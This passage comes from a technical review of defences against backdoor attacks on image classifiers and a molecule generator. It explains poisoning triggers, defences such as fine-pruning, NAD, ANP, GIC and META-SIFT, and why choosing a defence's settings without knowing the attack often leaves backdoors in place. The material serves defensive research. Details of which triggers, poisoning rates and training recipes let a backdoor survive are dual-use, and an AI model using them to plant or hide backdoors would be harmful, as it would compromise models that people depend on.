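- external images, used only for CIFAR-10, which they selected from ImageNet and shrank to the right size.

The seven attacks are the six that recur in this field and LF, whose trigger is a smooth pattern spread over the whole image. The seven defences are plain fine-tuning, NAD, ANP, NPD, FT-SAM, FST and SAU. NPD inserts a small filtering layer into the network and leaves the rest unchanged. FT-SAM fine-tunes the model so that its loss stays low even when its weights shift slightly. FST resets the final layer and keeps its new weights different from the old ones during fine-tuning. SAU searches for image changes that fool both the original model and the partly repaired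 copy in the same way, then trains the copy to resist them.

The table shows clean accuracy after repair for six of the seven, with BadNets on CIFAR-10. The last column shows results for external images after the adjustment described in the next part.

| Defence | Reserved | Brightness-shifted | Synthetic | External | External, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 88.72 | 88.23 | 86.19 | 76.42 | 85.06 |
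| FT-SAM | 90.20 | 89.72 | 87.82 | 79.66 | 86.99 |
| FST | 86.53 | 86.31 | 85.04 | 77.55 | 84.35 |
| SAU | 86.79 | 87.58 | 88.50 | 79.87 | 83.98 |
| ANP | 89.03 | 86.91 | 88.44 | 82.74 | 86.48 |
| NPD | 87.85 | 87.58 | 87.30 | 84.33 | 86.06 |

Attack success was below 4% in every case, so the source of the images affected only accuracy here. With fine-tuning, accuracy was 12.3 points lower with external images than with reserved ones, although both showed the same ten kinds of object. The drops were smaller for ANP and NPD, which change less of the network, at 6.3 and 3.5 points. Synthetic images reduced accuracy far less than external ones, and SAU did better with them than with reserved images.

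Images the model had seen in training preserved accuracy best across all the defences. But sometimes, such as when fine-tuning a model attacked with Blended, they failed to remove the backdoor and unfamiliar images worked better. Wei and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images push the weights further from their backdoored starting point. This is plausible because a model already classifies its own training images almost perfectly, so its loss on them is close to zero and fine-tuning on them changes the weights little. Unfamiliar images produce larger errors and therefore larger changes, which can break the backdoor but also reduce accuracy on the model's real task.

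The benefit isn't reliable. Where seen images already removed the backdoor well, unfamiliar ones made attack success more variable, sometimes lower and sometimes higher.

Wei and colleagues list the original tests of ANP and NAD among those that used clean images from the training set. Such images best preserve accuracy, so a defender with only outside images should expect to lose more of it than in those tests.

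### Adjusting the images to suit the model

Wei and colleagues' remedy, Guided Input Calibration (GIC), changes the clean images slightly before the repair so that the victim model finds them more familiar. The defender solves

min over g of Σ ℓ(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ), subject to ‖g(xᵢ) − xᵢ‖ₚ ≤ δ for every i

- xᵢ is a clean image and yᵢ its correct label.
- g is the adjustment, and g(xᵢ) is the adjusted image.
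- f is the victim model, whose weights stay fixed.
- ℓ is the classification loss.
- ‖·‖ₚ measures the size of the change, and δ is the largest change allowed.

In the experiments, g adds a separate pattern to each image. Each pattern starts at zero, and 100 optimisation steps update it to increase the model's confidence in the correct label. No pixel value may change by more than 0.1. The defender then runs an ordinary defence on the adjusted images.

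GIC raised the clean accuracy of fine-tuning with external images from 76.42% to 85.06%, which is 3.7 points below the result with reserved images. FT-SAM with external images gained between 5 and 8 points against BadNets, Blended and Input-Aware. On Tiny ImageNet, GIC raised the accuracy of a BadNets model repaired by FT-SAM with synthetic images from 15.39% to 39.62%. Min and colleagues measured 55.94% for a BadNets model on the same dataset before any defence, so the repaired model has probably lost much of its usefulness.

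Wei and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why GIC works. For a model with two classes, they prove that

‖φ(g(x)) − φ(x′)‖² ≤ 4M² − (4 / ‖W‖²) · (log((1 − p) / p))²

Here φ gives the vector of features that the network passes to its final layer, W is that layer's weights, and M is the largest norm a feature vector can have. The model classifies the training image x′ with the same confidence p as the adjusted image. At p = 0.5 the logarithm is zero and the bound is 4M², which holds for any two images. As the model becomes more confident, the bound tightens, so the adjusted image's features must be closer to those of x′.

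The proof does not require x′ to be a clean training image. For images of the attacker's target class, adding a trigger would be an effective way to make the model more confident of the correct label. An adjusted image that picked up something like the trigger would then teach the model again to associate the trigger with that class, much as SIG's poisoned images do. The limit δ is meant to prevent this, and Wei and colleagues report that the adjusted images did not look like poisoned ones, even for attacks that alter an image only slightly.

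Attack success rose slightly in many of their tests. For example, it went from 0.80% to 1.31% against BadNets for FT-SAM with external images. They attribute this to the same trade-off as before, in which familiar images preserve accuracy but do less to remove the backdoor.

GIC also requires the defender to set δ, the step size, the number of steps and the form of g. Wei and colleagues leave a fuller study of these choices to later work. A defender can watch clean accuracy change as δ grows, but can't tell whether a larger δ is reintroducing the trigger.

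### Finding clean images in suspect data

Someone who has downloaded only a model has to collect or generate a clean set, with the resulting loss in performance. Someone who also has the training data could use images from it, but would first need to know which ones the attacker had not poisoned. Wei and colleagues knew this because they had poisoned the data themselves, and they treat their results with training images as an upper limit.

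Picking the clean data at random from a poisoned training set isn't safe. If the attacker poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a random sample of 2,500 images would contain about 250 poisoned ones, or about 25 if the rate were 1%. Checking the images by eye may not catch SSBA's invisible noise or a clean-label attack.

In *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset in the Presence of Data Poisoning?* (2022), Zeng, Pan and colleagues mixed poisoned examples into the clean sets of five defences. The defences performed much worse even when fewer than 1% of the examples were poisoned, which is at most four images in a set of 500.

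Poisoned images in the defender's data can weaken the methods described so far in several ways. Fine-tuning on a poisoned image teaches the model the trigger again. In Fine-Pruning, images with the trigger activate the backdoor neurons, so those neurons no longer look dormant and may escape pruning. In NAD, the teacher learns from the same contaminated set and can pass the backdoor on to the student.

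Poisoned examples can also mislead a defender who is choosing settings. Suppose that four images in a validation set of 500 carry the trigger and the attacker's label. A fully repaired model would be marked wrong on all four, so it would score 0.8 percentage points lower than a model that still has the backdoor, if both did equally well on the other images. This gives the defender a small incentive to choose the worse repair.

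Zeng, Pan and colleagues found that neither people nor existing automatic tools could pick out clean examples precisely enough, and many of the selections were worse than random. Their method, META-SIFT, relies on how well a model trained on one part of the data performs on the other. A model trained only on clean examples has not learned the attacker's rule. For a stop sign with a yellow square that is labelled "speed limit", it predicts "stop", so its loss is high. A model trained on both clean and poisoned examples has learned both rules, so its loss is low on both kinds.

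META-SIFT therefore looks for a way to split the dataset so that a model trained on the first part has a high loss on the second. This is a bilevel problem, in which an inner optimisation trains a model on the examples currently selected as clean and an outer one changes the selection to increase that model's loss on the rest. Training a new model for every possible selection would take far too long, so the method uses approximations.

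Finding a small clean subset is easier than finding every poisoned example. A defender who needs 500 clean images out of 50,000 can discard anything doubtful, including thousands of clean images, as long as those that remain are clean. But the method depends on poisoned examples being distinguishable from clean ones. Clean-label attacks should be harder to sift out, because a model trained on clean data may have a low loss on many of the poisoned images.

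### Cleansing without labels

Images from outside the training data are much easier to find than correctly labelled ones. Fine-tuning, FT-SAM and GIC all need labels because they measure the model's loss against the correct answer. BCU, a distillation method in the survey by Dunnett and colleagues, doesn't need labels because it uses the victim model as the teacher.

The student starts as a copy of the victim. The defender resets a share of the weights in every layer to random values, with a larger share in the deeper layers. This badly damages both the ordinary task and the backdoor. The student then learns to match the teacher's class probabilities on the defender's images. These probabilities replace labels, so the images can be unlabelled and can even show things outside the model's classes. They only have to be the right size for the network.

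A student trained on images without the trigger should relearn only the ordinary task. If triggered images got into the unlabelled set, the teacher would label them as the attacker's class and the student would learn to do the same. Such contamination is unlikely with photographs from an unrelated source, but quite possible if the defender takes unlabelled images from the suspect training set.

BCU has its own settings, mainly how many weights to reset in each layer. Resetting too few may leave part of the backdoor in place, while resetting too many gives the student more to relearn from whatever images are available. Without labels, the defender can't measure clean accuracy directly, but can check how often the student agrees with the victim model, which is usually right on clean images.

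Dunnett and colleagues did not test BCU because a fair test would need several sources of outside images, which would take too much computing time. Results from Wei and colleagues suggest that the choice of source could matter a great deal. But their defences learned from labels, whereas a student in BCU learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities. These contain more information about the original task and might make unfamiliar images less harmful.

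## Why is it hard to choose a defence's settings without knowing the attack?

Nearly every defence has a setting that controls how much it changes the model, such as the share of neurons to prune or the learning rate for fine-tuning. Stronger settings tend to remove more of the backdoor but do more damage to the ordinary task. A defence works at any setting strong enough to remove the backdoor and weak enough to keep the loss of clean accuracy acceptable. No such setting exists if even the weakest one that removes the backdoor lowers clean accuracy too much.

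The defender can find the setting at which a defence starts to damage the model by trying stronger and stronger settings and measuring clean accuracy after each one. But these measurements don't show which setting is strong enough to remove the attack. In the pruning experiments by Liu and colleagues, clean accuracy stayed flat until after the attack had collapsed, so a defender who measured only clean accuracy couldn't tell at which setting the attack had stopped working, or whether it had stopped at all.

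The sensible choice is the strongest setting that keeps clean accuracy acceptable, but the defender can't check whether it removes the backdoor, because the strength needed depends on the attack.

### A pruning sweep on a molecule generator

In *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models*, Wang, Karim and colleagues (2025) attacked DiGress, a model that generates molecules as graphs, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. DiGress starts from a random graph and corrects it step by step until it resembles the molecules in its training data.

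To plant the backdoor, they inserted three atoms joined by very rare bonds into 5% of the training molecules. They also trained the model to associate these molecules with a different distribution of random starting graphs. An attacker who controls the starting graph can then make the model produce chemically impossible molecules. Attack success is the share of molecules that are invalid when the model starts from the attacker's distribution. Clean validity, the share of ordinary molecules that obey the rules of chemistry, replaces clean accuracy.

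The defence was fine-pruning, with five passes of fine-tuning over clean molecules. On QM9, a dataset of small molecules, Wang, Karim and colleagues got these results:

| Neurons pruned | Attack success | Clean validity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 97% |
| 10% | 95% | 97% |
| 20% | 67% | 97% |
| 30% | 54% | 86% |
| 40% | 47% | 55% |

A defender who prunes in steps of 10% and stops at the last step before validity falls will stop at 20%, when the attack still works 67% of the time. Allowing a drop of 4 points, the limit Liu and colleagues used, leads to the same stopping point. A defender who accepts a drop of 11 points can prune 30%, but the attack still works 54% of the time.

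The 40% row is harder to interpret because an attack counts as successful whenever the molecule is invalid, and at this level 45% of ordinary molecules are invalid too. Damage to the model alone would produce roughly the observed 47% attack success, so the backdoor may be gone, but the model is no longer much use. At 20%, only 3% of ordinary molecules are invalid, so the backdoor must account for nearly all of the 67% attack success.

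Fine-tuning without pruning was even less effective, although it would have looked even better to the defender. After 100 passes over the clean molecules, validity was 99% or 100%, but attack success was still 98% or 99%.

### What moves the removal point

Whether a defence's settings work depends heavily on the trigger. Xu and colleagues ran BackdoorBench's versions of fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD with the same settings against two attacks, BadNets and Blended, and counted a backdoor as removed if attack success fell to 5% or less. All three defences removed BadNets from all eleven victim models, but none removed Blended from any of eight. Average attack success with Blended was still 87.5% after fine-tuning, 67.6% after NAD and 13.0% after fine-pruning.

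A lower poisoning rate can also make a backdoor harder to remove. Xu and colleagues planted BadNets at rates of 1% and 10%. Before any defence, the attack worked about equally well at both rates (94% and 97% of the time). Removal was less reliable at 1%, where only one of four defences, fine-pruning with 40% of channels removed, eliminated the backdoor from all three models. Three models are too few to measure the effect precisely.

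How the attacker trained the victim model can matter just as much. Training usually lowers the learning rate towards the end so that the weights settle. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD removed BadNets in all 33 attempts when the victim was trained this way. With the same settings, they succeeded in only 15 of 33 when Xu and colleagues kept the victim's learning rate constant. Someone who downloads a finished model often has no record of its training schedule.

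The architecture can change what a setting does. Liu and colleagues pruned the last convolutional layer, which makes sense if everything the network computes before that point passes through it. In a ResNet, a shortcut carries the output of earlier layers around that layer and adds it back afterwards. When Xu and colleagues first pruned the layer in a ResNet, the network barely changed. They then pruned the combined output, but this removed none of the backdoors in 88 attempts, even with 95% of the channels pruned.

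No amount of pruning in that layer was enough on those victims. But when Xu and colleagues trained new victims for 100 passes at a learning rate of 0.01, instead of 40 passes at 0.1, pruning 30% of the same layer reduced average attack success to 2.0%. Changing only the learning rate left it at 11.9%. They don't identify the cause, and the 100-pass recipe produced a slightly weaker backdoor even before pruning.

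### Settings that can be too weak or too strong

Xu and colleagues also tested two common defences at several strengths on fourteen CIFAR-10 models. The models had the same BadNets backdoor, poisoning rate and training recipe, and differed only in their random seeds.

| Defence and setting | Backdoors removed | Average attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning, 20% of channels | 10 of 14 | 6.2% |
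| Fine-pruning, 30% | 14 of 14 | 1.6% |
| Fine-pruning, 40% | 14 of 14 | 1.4% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 0 of 14 | 85.6% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 1 of 14 | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 14 of 14 | 1.8% |

Pruning too small a share of a model can leave a backdoor in place, while pruning too much lowers accuracy unnecessarily. Pruning 20% would have failed on four of the fourteen models, and attack success was still 31.8% in the worst case. In a test on eight victim models, however, pruning 20%, 30% or 40% removed every backdoor, and clean accuracy fell by 1.1, 2.1 and 3.4 points respectively. There, pruning 40% instead of 20% lost another 2.3 points without removing any more backdoors.

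Fine-tuning has a sharper boundary between settings that remove the backdoor and settings that don't. A low learning rate changes the weights too little to remove it, while a high rate removes it but also damages some of what the model had learned about its ordinary task. Clean accuracy fell by about 1.2 points at a rate of 0.02 and 4.3 points at 0.05. A defender who chose the rate by clean accuracy would pick the lower one and leave the backdoor in place.

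Training for longer is not a reliable substitute. When Xu and colleagues ran six fine-tuning and fine-pruning configurations for 100 passes instead of 10, the number of successful removals rose only from 37 to 42 out of 48.

Neural Cleanse repairs a model only if the abnormality of some class exceeds a cut-off. If the cut-off is too high, the method leaves backdoored models unrepaired, and if it is too low, the method repairs models that don't need it. In one set of BackdoorBench runs, Xu and colleagues found that it missed three of eleven backdoored models and flagged five of eleven matching models with no working backdoor. For one random seed, it flagged the clean model and passed the backdoored one, so no cut-off could have classified both correctly.

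Repairing a model that was wrongly flagged as backdoored reduces its accuracy. In Xu and colleagues' own version of Neural Cleanse, the loss was between 2.8 and 3.7 points. Because there is no real trigger to find, the search produces a large, diffuse pattern, and training the model to ignore that pattern makes it less accurate.

The settings of the search also affect which models exceed the cut-off. An early version of the code used a fixed penalty on patch size and couldn't make a patch as bright as the white BadNets square. The search produced larger patches as a result, so the target class stood out less. That version flagged nine of fourteen backdoored models, and the corrected one flagged all fourteen.

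The next two methods work on the training data, and both require the defender to guess how much of it the attacker poisoned. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) isolates the examples that the model learns fastest, which are likely to be poisoned, and makes the model unlearn them. The defender chooses what fraction to isolate.

Suppose the defender isolates 500 images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. If the attacker poisoned 5,000 images, all 500 may be poisoned, and because they share a trigger, unlearning them can weaken the whole backdoor. If the attacker poisoned only 50, at least 450 of the isolated images are clean, and unlearning those harms the model's performance on its ordinary task. Isolating fewer images reduces that harm but may leave too few poisoned ones for the model to unlearn the trigger.

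The worst case is a dataset with no poison, because every example the defence isolates is then clean. In Xu and colleagues' tests, ABL lowered clean accuracy by 9.4 points on models backdoored with BadNets and by 33.2 points on matching models with no working backdoor.

Spectral Signatures, which is also in BackdoorBench, looks for poisoned examples in the network's internal features. For each class, it finds the direction v along which the features vary most, then gives image i this score:

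score = ((zᵢ − z̄) · v)²

Here zᵢ is the image's list of feature values and z̄ is the average list for its class. Poisoned images tend to lie far from the average in that direction and so get high scores. In the method's original form, the defender assumes the attacker poisoned at most ε images, removes the 1.5ε highest-scoring images from each class, and retrains the model on the rest.

Suppose the attacker takes 2,500 CIFAR-10 images from nine classes, adds a trigger and relabels them as the tenth. A defender who assumes there are 500 poisoned images removes 750 images from each class. At least 1,750 poisoned images remain, about 4% of the reduced dataset, which is enough for many attacks.

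A defender who correctly assumes 2,500 poisoned images, but doesn't know which class the attacker chose, removes 3,750 images from every class. This may remove all the poison, but it leaves fewer than 1,000 of the about 4,720 images in each of the nine other classes.

### Oracle selection

Oracle selection means choosing a defence's setting by measuring how often the attack still succeeds, which researchers can do because they planted the backdoor. The result shows how well the defence can work at its best setting, but a real defender may have no way to find that setting.

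To set ANP's pruning threshold, BackdoorBench tries a range of values and discards any that lower clean accuracy by more than 10% of its original value, or about nine points. From the rest, it keeps the one with the lowest attack success on the test set.

Xu and colleagues reanalysed the saved results using a rule that ignores attack success and prunes as much as possible within the same accuracy limit. On backdoored models, the two rules picked the same threshold in 97 of 110 runs. ANP removed the backdoor equally often under both, including from all eleven models attacked with BadNets.

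On models with no backdoor, the rules agreed in only 35 of 110 runs. Most of these models were trained on 50,000 images of which ten were poisoned, too few to plant a working backdoor. ANP lowered the accuracy of the models matched to BadNets by an average of 2.49 points with the benchmark's rule and 6.44 points with the rule that ignores attack success. For the models matched to WaNet, the corresponding losses were 1.78 and 6.79 points. Before the analysis, Xu and colleagues had predicted that the two BadNets figures would be within one point of each other.

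The gap arises because a clean model misclassifies a few triggered images as the target class. In the BadNets comparison, this happened less than 1% of the time before any pruning. The benchmark's rule selects the pruning threshold with the lowest such error rate. Which threshold that is depends mostly on chance, and it often prunes very little, so the accuracy loss ranged from zero to 8.84 points across the eleven models. The other rule always prunes up to the limit, even when there is nothing to remove.

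For ANP, oracle selection hardly exaggerated how well the defence removes backdoors, but it made the defence look safer than it is for someone who doesn't know whether their model has a backdoor.

Attack success can influence a result even without a formal search, as Xu and colleagues' version of NAD shows. At first, it removed none of the 14 backdoors. They had fine-tuned the teacher at a learning rate of 0.01, which leaves this backdoor almost intact, as the table above shows, so the student was learning from a teacher that still had it. After they rebuilt the teacher at a rate of 0.05, NAD removed 13 of the 14 backdoors and left the last with an attack success of 13.8%.

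They could diagnose the fault because they could measure attack success. A real defender, who can't measure this, would have seen a teacher with good clean accuracy, probably better than the working teacher's, and would have had no reason to change it. Correcting a mistake differs from picking the best-scoring setting, but here it also depended on measuring attack success.

### Can the defender avoid the choice?

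A stopping rule based on clean accuracy can work, but perhaps only if it allows a large loss of accuracy. In the ANP results, pruning up to a limit of about nine points removed backdoors as often as oracle selection did, but few users would accept that loss. When Xu and colleagues used their own version of ANP with a limit of two points, it removed 3 of 14 backdoors and left average attack success at 50.9%. The two versions also differed in other ways, so the limit may not explain the whole gap.

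Pruning a model until its accuracy falls to a set limit means the defender must choose that limit instead of a pruning threshold, and assumes that the backdoor will disappear before the model reaches it. The limit is hard to apply with a small clean dataset. With 100 held-out images and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points, which is too large to reliably detect a two-point loss. Testing the original and pruned models on the same images reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it.

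Another approach is to find a default setting strong enough to stop any likely attack without ruining the model. Fine-pruning at 30% or 40% looks like such a default in the table of fourteen models, but those models share one attack and one training recipe. BackdoorBench's fine-tuning settings also look safe against BadNets, but they barely affect Blended. A defender who tuned a defence on their own BadNets backdoor could likewise choose settings that fail against other attacks.

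A fixed setting can fail even when the attack and the training recipe stay the same. Xu and colleagues used ANP to prune a fixed 20% of neurons in eight backdoored models that differed only in their random seeds. It removed the backdoor from five and destroyed two of the models, so the same setting was too strong for some and too weak for at least one other. A defender who uses a default setting is therefore assuming that their model resembles the ones the defence's designers tested, and clean accuracy can show only whether the setting was too strong.

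A defence with fewer settings is easier to run, and its results are easier to reproduce. Wu and colleagues left methods out of BackdoorBench if they had too many hyperparameters or gave very different results at the same settings. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about the methods that are hardest to tune.

Even a single setting can be hard to choose without knowing the attack. Changing only the learning rate took fine-tuning from removing none of the fourteen backdoors to removing all of them. CLP needs only a pruning threshold, but the defender still has to choose it without knowing how often the attack still succeeds.

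A method can also drop a setting by building in an assumption. Dunnett and colleagues do this in their defence for object detectors, which searches for pixel changes that make the detector misname an object or miss one. The search gives more weight to whichever error is closer to happening, so the defender doesn't have to choose between them. The method assumes that the attack causes one of these two errors, and it leaves out attacks that make the detector report objects that aren't there. The defender must still set the size of the pixel changes, the number of search steps and the weight of the repair loss.

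## How much do results change when the published settings are kept?

A defender who can't measure attack success often runs a defence with the settings in its published code. Those settings come from the designers' experiments, usually on a few small datasets. Abad and colleagues examined how well such settings work elsewhere. They surveyed how researchers test defences, then ran a selection of defences without tuning them.

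The survey by Abad and colleagues covers 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading conferences on AI and computer security. About 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Most papers used three datasets and one to five attacks, of which BadNets and Blended were the most common. The survey found that most designers chose their settings by experiment and gave no clear method for choosing them in a new situation.

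### One set of defaults on three datasets

In their own experiments, Abad and colleagues used the official code of 16 defences (they sometimes say 15) with all its default settings. They used MNIST, ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes. The victim models were three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate.

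The five attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Narcissus (a clean-label attack) and AdvDoor (whose trigger is a single pattern computed to mislead a network on many different images). Poisoning rates ranged from 0.5% to 20%. Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments. Excluding two methods they used only for detection, 2,798 runs succeeded and took more than 170 days of computing time.

The table shows results for five of the defences at a poisoning rate of 1%, averaged over attacks and networks. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent. Trap and Replace confines the backdoor to a small part of the network and then replaces that part.

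| Defence | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| META-SIFT | 12.3 / 22.7 | 70.8 / 0.2 |
| NAD | 64.5 / 33.2 | 0.1 / 50.0 |
| I-BAU | 40.2 / 24.6 | 2.1 / 0.9 |
| Trap and Replace | 55.2 / 18.1 | 14.6 / 2.9 |
| Spectral Signatures | 57.9 / 63.5 | 16.0 / 84.6 |

Without a defence, the attacked models averaged about 75% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 71% on ImageNet-1K, and the attacks succeeded about 74% of the time on both. The ImageNet-1K figures leave out AdvDoor and Narcissus, which hardly worked there even against undefended models.

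META-SIFT, which picks out clean examples from a suspect training set, varied the most between datasets under the same default settings. It was the best defence on ImageNet-1K, the harder dataset, where accuracy stayed at about 71% at every poisoning rate and attack success never rose above 1.4%. On CIFAR-100, it was nearly useless. Accuracy was only 9% to 13%, and attack success rose from 8.3% at the lowest poisoning rate to 68.3% at the highest.

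Abad and colleagues don't explain the difference. META-SIFT selects a small subset, so a model trained mainly on it would have few examples of each class, which could explain the low accuracy on CIFAR-100. But accuracy should then have been even lower on ImageNet-1K, which has ten times as many classes, unless the networks there had already learned the task from other data.

NAD showed the opposite pattern. It was among the best defences on MNIST and CIFAR-100, but it reduced accuracy on ImageNet-1K to 0.1%, which is what a model gets by putting every image in the same one of 1,000 classes. If that class is the attacker's target, attack success is 100%, and otherwise it is 0%. The average attack success of 50% therefore probably means that about half of the ruined models put every image in the target class, and it is weak evidence of whether the backdoor survived.

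The averages also leave out failed runs. PDB, which plants its own harmless backdoor during training to counter the attacker's, did as well as NAD on the two smaller datasets. On ImageNet-1K it didn't finish within ten hours, so it has no score there.

### Measuring consistency

To compare how well the defaults carry over, Abad and colleagues defined the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS). For one defence, it is

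MADS = (1 / (E · N)) · Σₑ Σᵢ | ASR(e, i) − μ(e) |, where μ(e) = (1 / N) · Σᵢ ASR(e, i)

- e is an experiment, meaning one combination of attack, network and poisoning rate, and E is the number of experiments.
- i is a dataset, and N is the number of datasets.
- ASR(e, i) is the attack success rate that remains after the defence.
- μ(e) is the average of those rates over the datasets.

Suppose a defence leaves attack success at 5% on MNIST, 10% on CIFAR-100 and 45% on ImageNet-1K. The average is 20%, the three results differ from it by 15, 10 and 25 points, and the score is the mean of those differences, about 16.7. A defence that left attack success at 90% on all three datasets would score zero, the best possible result, even though it barely weakened the attack.

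The score also doesn't account for clean accuracy. Only I-BAU, Trap and Replace, and PDB scored close to zero. I-BAU's accuracy on ImageNet-1K was between 1.0% and 2.1%, and a model that misclassifies nearly everything may rarely choose the attacker's class. Trap and Replace kept only about a fifth of the original accuracy on ImageNet-1K. PDB finished on only two datasets, so its score can reflect only those. Abad and colleagues point out that none of the three defences had been shown to work on all three datasets with its default settings.

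### Ten runs of the same experiment

Results can also vary by chance between runs with the same settings. Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times for each defence, using BadNets at a poisoning rate of 0.5% on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them.

A defender usually repairs a model only once, so if attack success varies between runs while accuracy stays the same, the defender can't tell whether the run was lucky. The variation also makes small differences between published results hard to interpret. For example, attack success on CIFAR-100 after NAD was lower at a poisoning rate of 5% (20.5%) than at 1% (33.2%), which may be partly chance. The META-SIFT contrast appears at all four poisoning rates and is too large and too consistent to be explained by chance.

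Some of the variation comes from the attack. Xu and colleagues used BackdoorBench's settings to train eleven models backdoored with WaNet, changing only the random seed. Before any defence, the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time on eight of them, but only 64%, 37% and 75% on the other three, which had normal clean accuracy. Someone who tested a defence on just one of those three could credit the defence with removing a backdoor that had never fully formed.

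### Would tuning have helped?

Abad and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to their method, which is that using default settings probably made them underestimate what several defences can do. They still consider it the only fair and realistic choice, because tuning some methods harder than others would distort the comparison, and a real defender doesn't know which attack to tune for.

How much the objection matters depends on how a defence failed. A defender who runs I-BAU on an ImageNet-1K model and gets 2% accuracy will notice at once. They can then try smaller steps or stop earlier, and check the result on clean images. The default results therefore probably exaggerate the damage a careful defender would accept, but they don't show whether a gentler setting would still remove the backdoor.

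Tuning helps much less when accuracy looks good but the backdoor survives. Incompatibility Clustering tries to separate poisoned training images from clean ones by grouping images that are easy to learn together. On CIFAR-100 at a 5% poisoning rate, the worse defence again had the higher clean accuracy. Incompatibility Clustering left the models with 66.7% accuracy, against 61.8% for NAD, but the attack still succeeded 80.0% of the time, against 20.5% for NAD.

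The experiments don't show whether the default settings are bad or the method doesn't suit large datasets. A better test would tune every defence with equal effort, using only clean accuracy, and measure attack success only once, after tuning. Abad and colleagues recommend equal tuning effort for any comparison that involves tuning. Otherwise, designers can tune their own defence carefully and run the others on default settings.

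### Changing one setting at a time

Wu and colleagues' BackdoorBench tests the effect of settings in a more controlled way, varying one important setting for each of several defences and keeping everything else fixed. The tests used CIFAR-10, one network (PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18), and the BadNets and Blended attacks at a poisoning rate of 5%.

The pruning methods were the most sensitive. The pruning setting strongly affected both clean accuracy and attack success for ANP, CLP and EP, which looks for neurons with an unusual distribution of activity. In NAD, giving a large weight to matching the teacher badly reduced accuracy, while a small weight left the Blended backdoor in place. The settings tested for ABL and I-BAU made little difference. Wu and colleagues attribute this to both methods making the model unlearn poisoned examples, either real or reconstructed.

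I-BAU's setting hardly mattered on CIFAR-10, but the method's accuracy collapsed on ImageNet-1K in tests by Abad and colleagues. Varying one setting on one dataset shows how carefully a defender must choose that setting there, but not whether the method's other defaults suit another dataset.

ABL was also sensitive to the poisoning rate when Wu and colleagues tested it against the label-consistent attack, a clean-label attack that makes the poisoned images harder to classify. ABL isolated the 500 training images it ranked as most suspicious. All 500 were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 10%, but none were when it was 5%. In that case, ABL made the model unlearn 500 clean images and left the backdoor in place. For a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, a rate of 10% means the attacker has altered every image in the target class, which is an unusually easy case for the defence.

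Fine-tuning depended on the poisoning rate for a different reason. The backdoored model already classified 99% of the defender's clean images correctly at a poisoning rate of 5%, but only 92% at 10%. It therefore had more to learn from those images at 10%, and fine-tuning with the same settings changed its neurons much more. As a result, attack success after fine-tuning tended to be highest at intermediate poisoning rates. The poisoning rate also affected ANP, which pruned 328 neurons against SIG at 5% and 466 at 10%.

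### The same recipe in two codebases

Copying a defence's settings exactly may not reproduce its results. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned models backdoored with BadNets in BackdoorBench and in their own code, using the same learning rate of 0.01, 100 passes and 5% of the training data. Fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all eleven models in BackdoorBench, leaving average attack success at 1.5%, but from only one of eight in their own code, leaving it at 36.9%. NAD left attack success at 1.4% in BackdoorBench and 48% in their own code.

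The victim models were trained with the two recipes that had made such a difference to last-layer pruning. BackdoorBench's recipe uses 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, and Xu and colleagues' uses 40 epochs at 0.1. Fine-tuning and NAD showed a similar pattern on the retrained victim models, three of which used BackdoorBench's full recipe and three only its learning rate.

| How the victim was trained | Attack success after fine-tuning | Attack success after NAD |
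|---|---|---|
| 100 passes, learning rate 0.01 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 40 passes, learning rate 0.01 | 13.2% | 44.3% |

With BackdoorBench's full recipe, fine-tuning and NAD also worked in the second codebase, so the defence code was not the main problem. With only the learning rate changed, fine-tuning removed one of three backdoors and NAD removed none. These results come from a small sample of three victim models per recipe.

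A defender can copy a benchmark's settings but not the attacker's training recipe, so a success rate of eleven out of eleven applies only to models trained in the same way as the benchmark's.

### Earlier warnings

*On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (Veldanda and Garg, 2020) criticises designers for testing defences against too few versions of each attack, making narrow assumptions about triggers, and not considering attackers who know the defence. Garg had helped develop both BadNets and Fine-Pruning. The paper shows that when the attacker trained a face-recognition model with different hyperparameters, clean images also activated the backdoor neurons, and Fine-Pruning failed on a backdoor it had previously removed.

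Veldanda and Garg also compared defences on nine backdoored models and counted a defence as successful if the attack success rate was below 20%. Fine-Pruning succeeded on one model. Neural Cleanse succeeded on three, but for two of those the researchers had to supply the target class.

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested three detectors in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*. They used only the kinds of attack each detector was meant to catch, and varied ordinary conditions such as the dataset, the network or the poisoning rate.

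For Neural Cleanse, they proved that the method can't work on a model with two classes. Suppose the reconstructed patches have sizes a and b, with a smaller than b. The median is (a + b) / 2, so both patches lie (b − a) / 2 away from it, and the median distance is also (b − a) / 2. The abnormality score is therefore always

((b − a) / 2) / (1.4826 · (b − a) / 2) = 1 / 1.4826 ≈ 0.67

This is below the cut-off of 2, so Neural Cleanse labels every such model clean. It also did badly on large networks: across four networks and two datasets, it distinguished the backdoored model from the clean one in only one of eight cases.

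The second detector, ABS, looks for single neurons that can push any image into one class. It missed backdoors planted at a poisoning rate of 11%, even though the attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time. Qiu and colleagues suggest that these backdoors were spread over many neurons.

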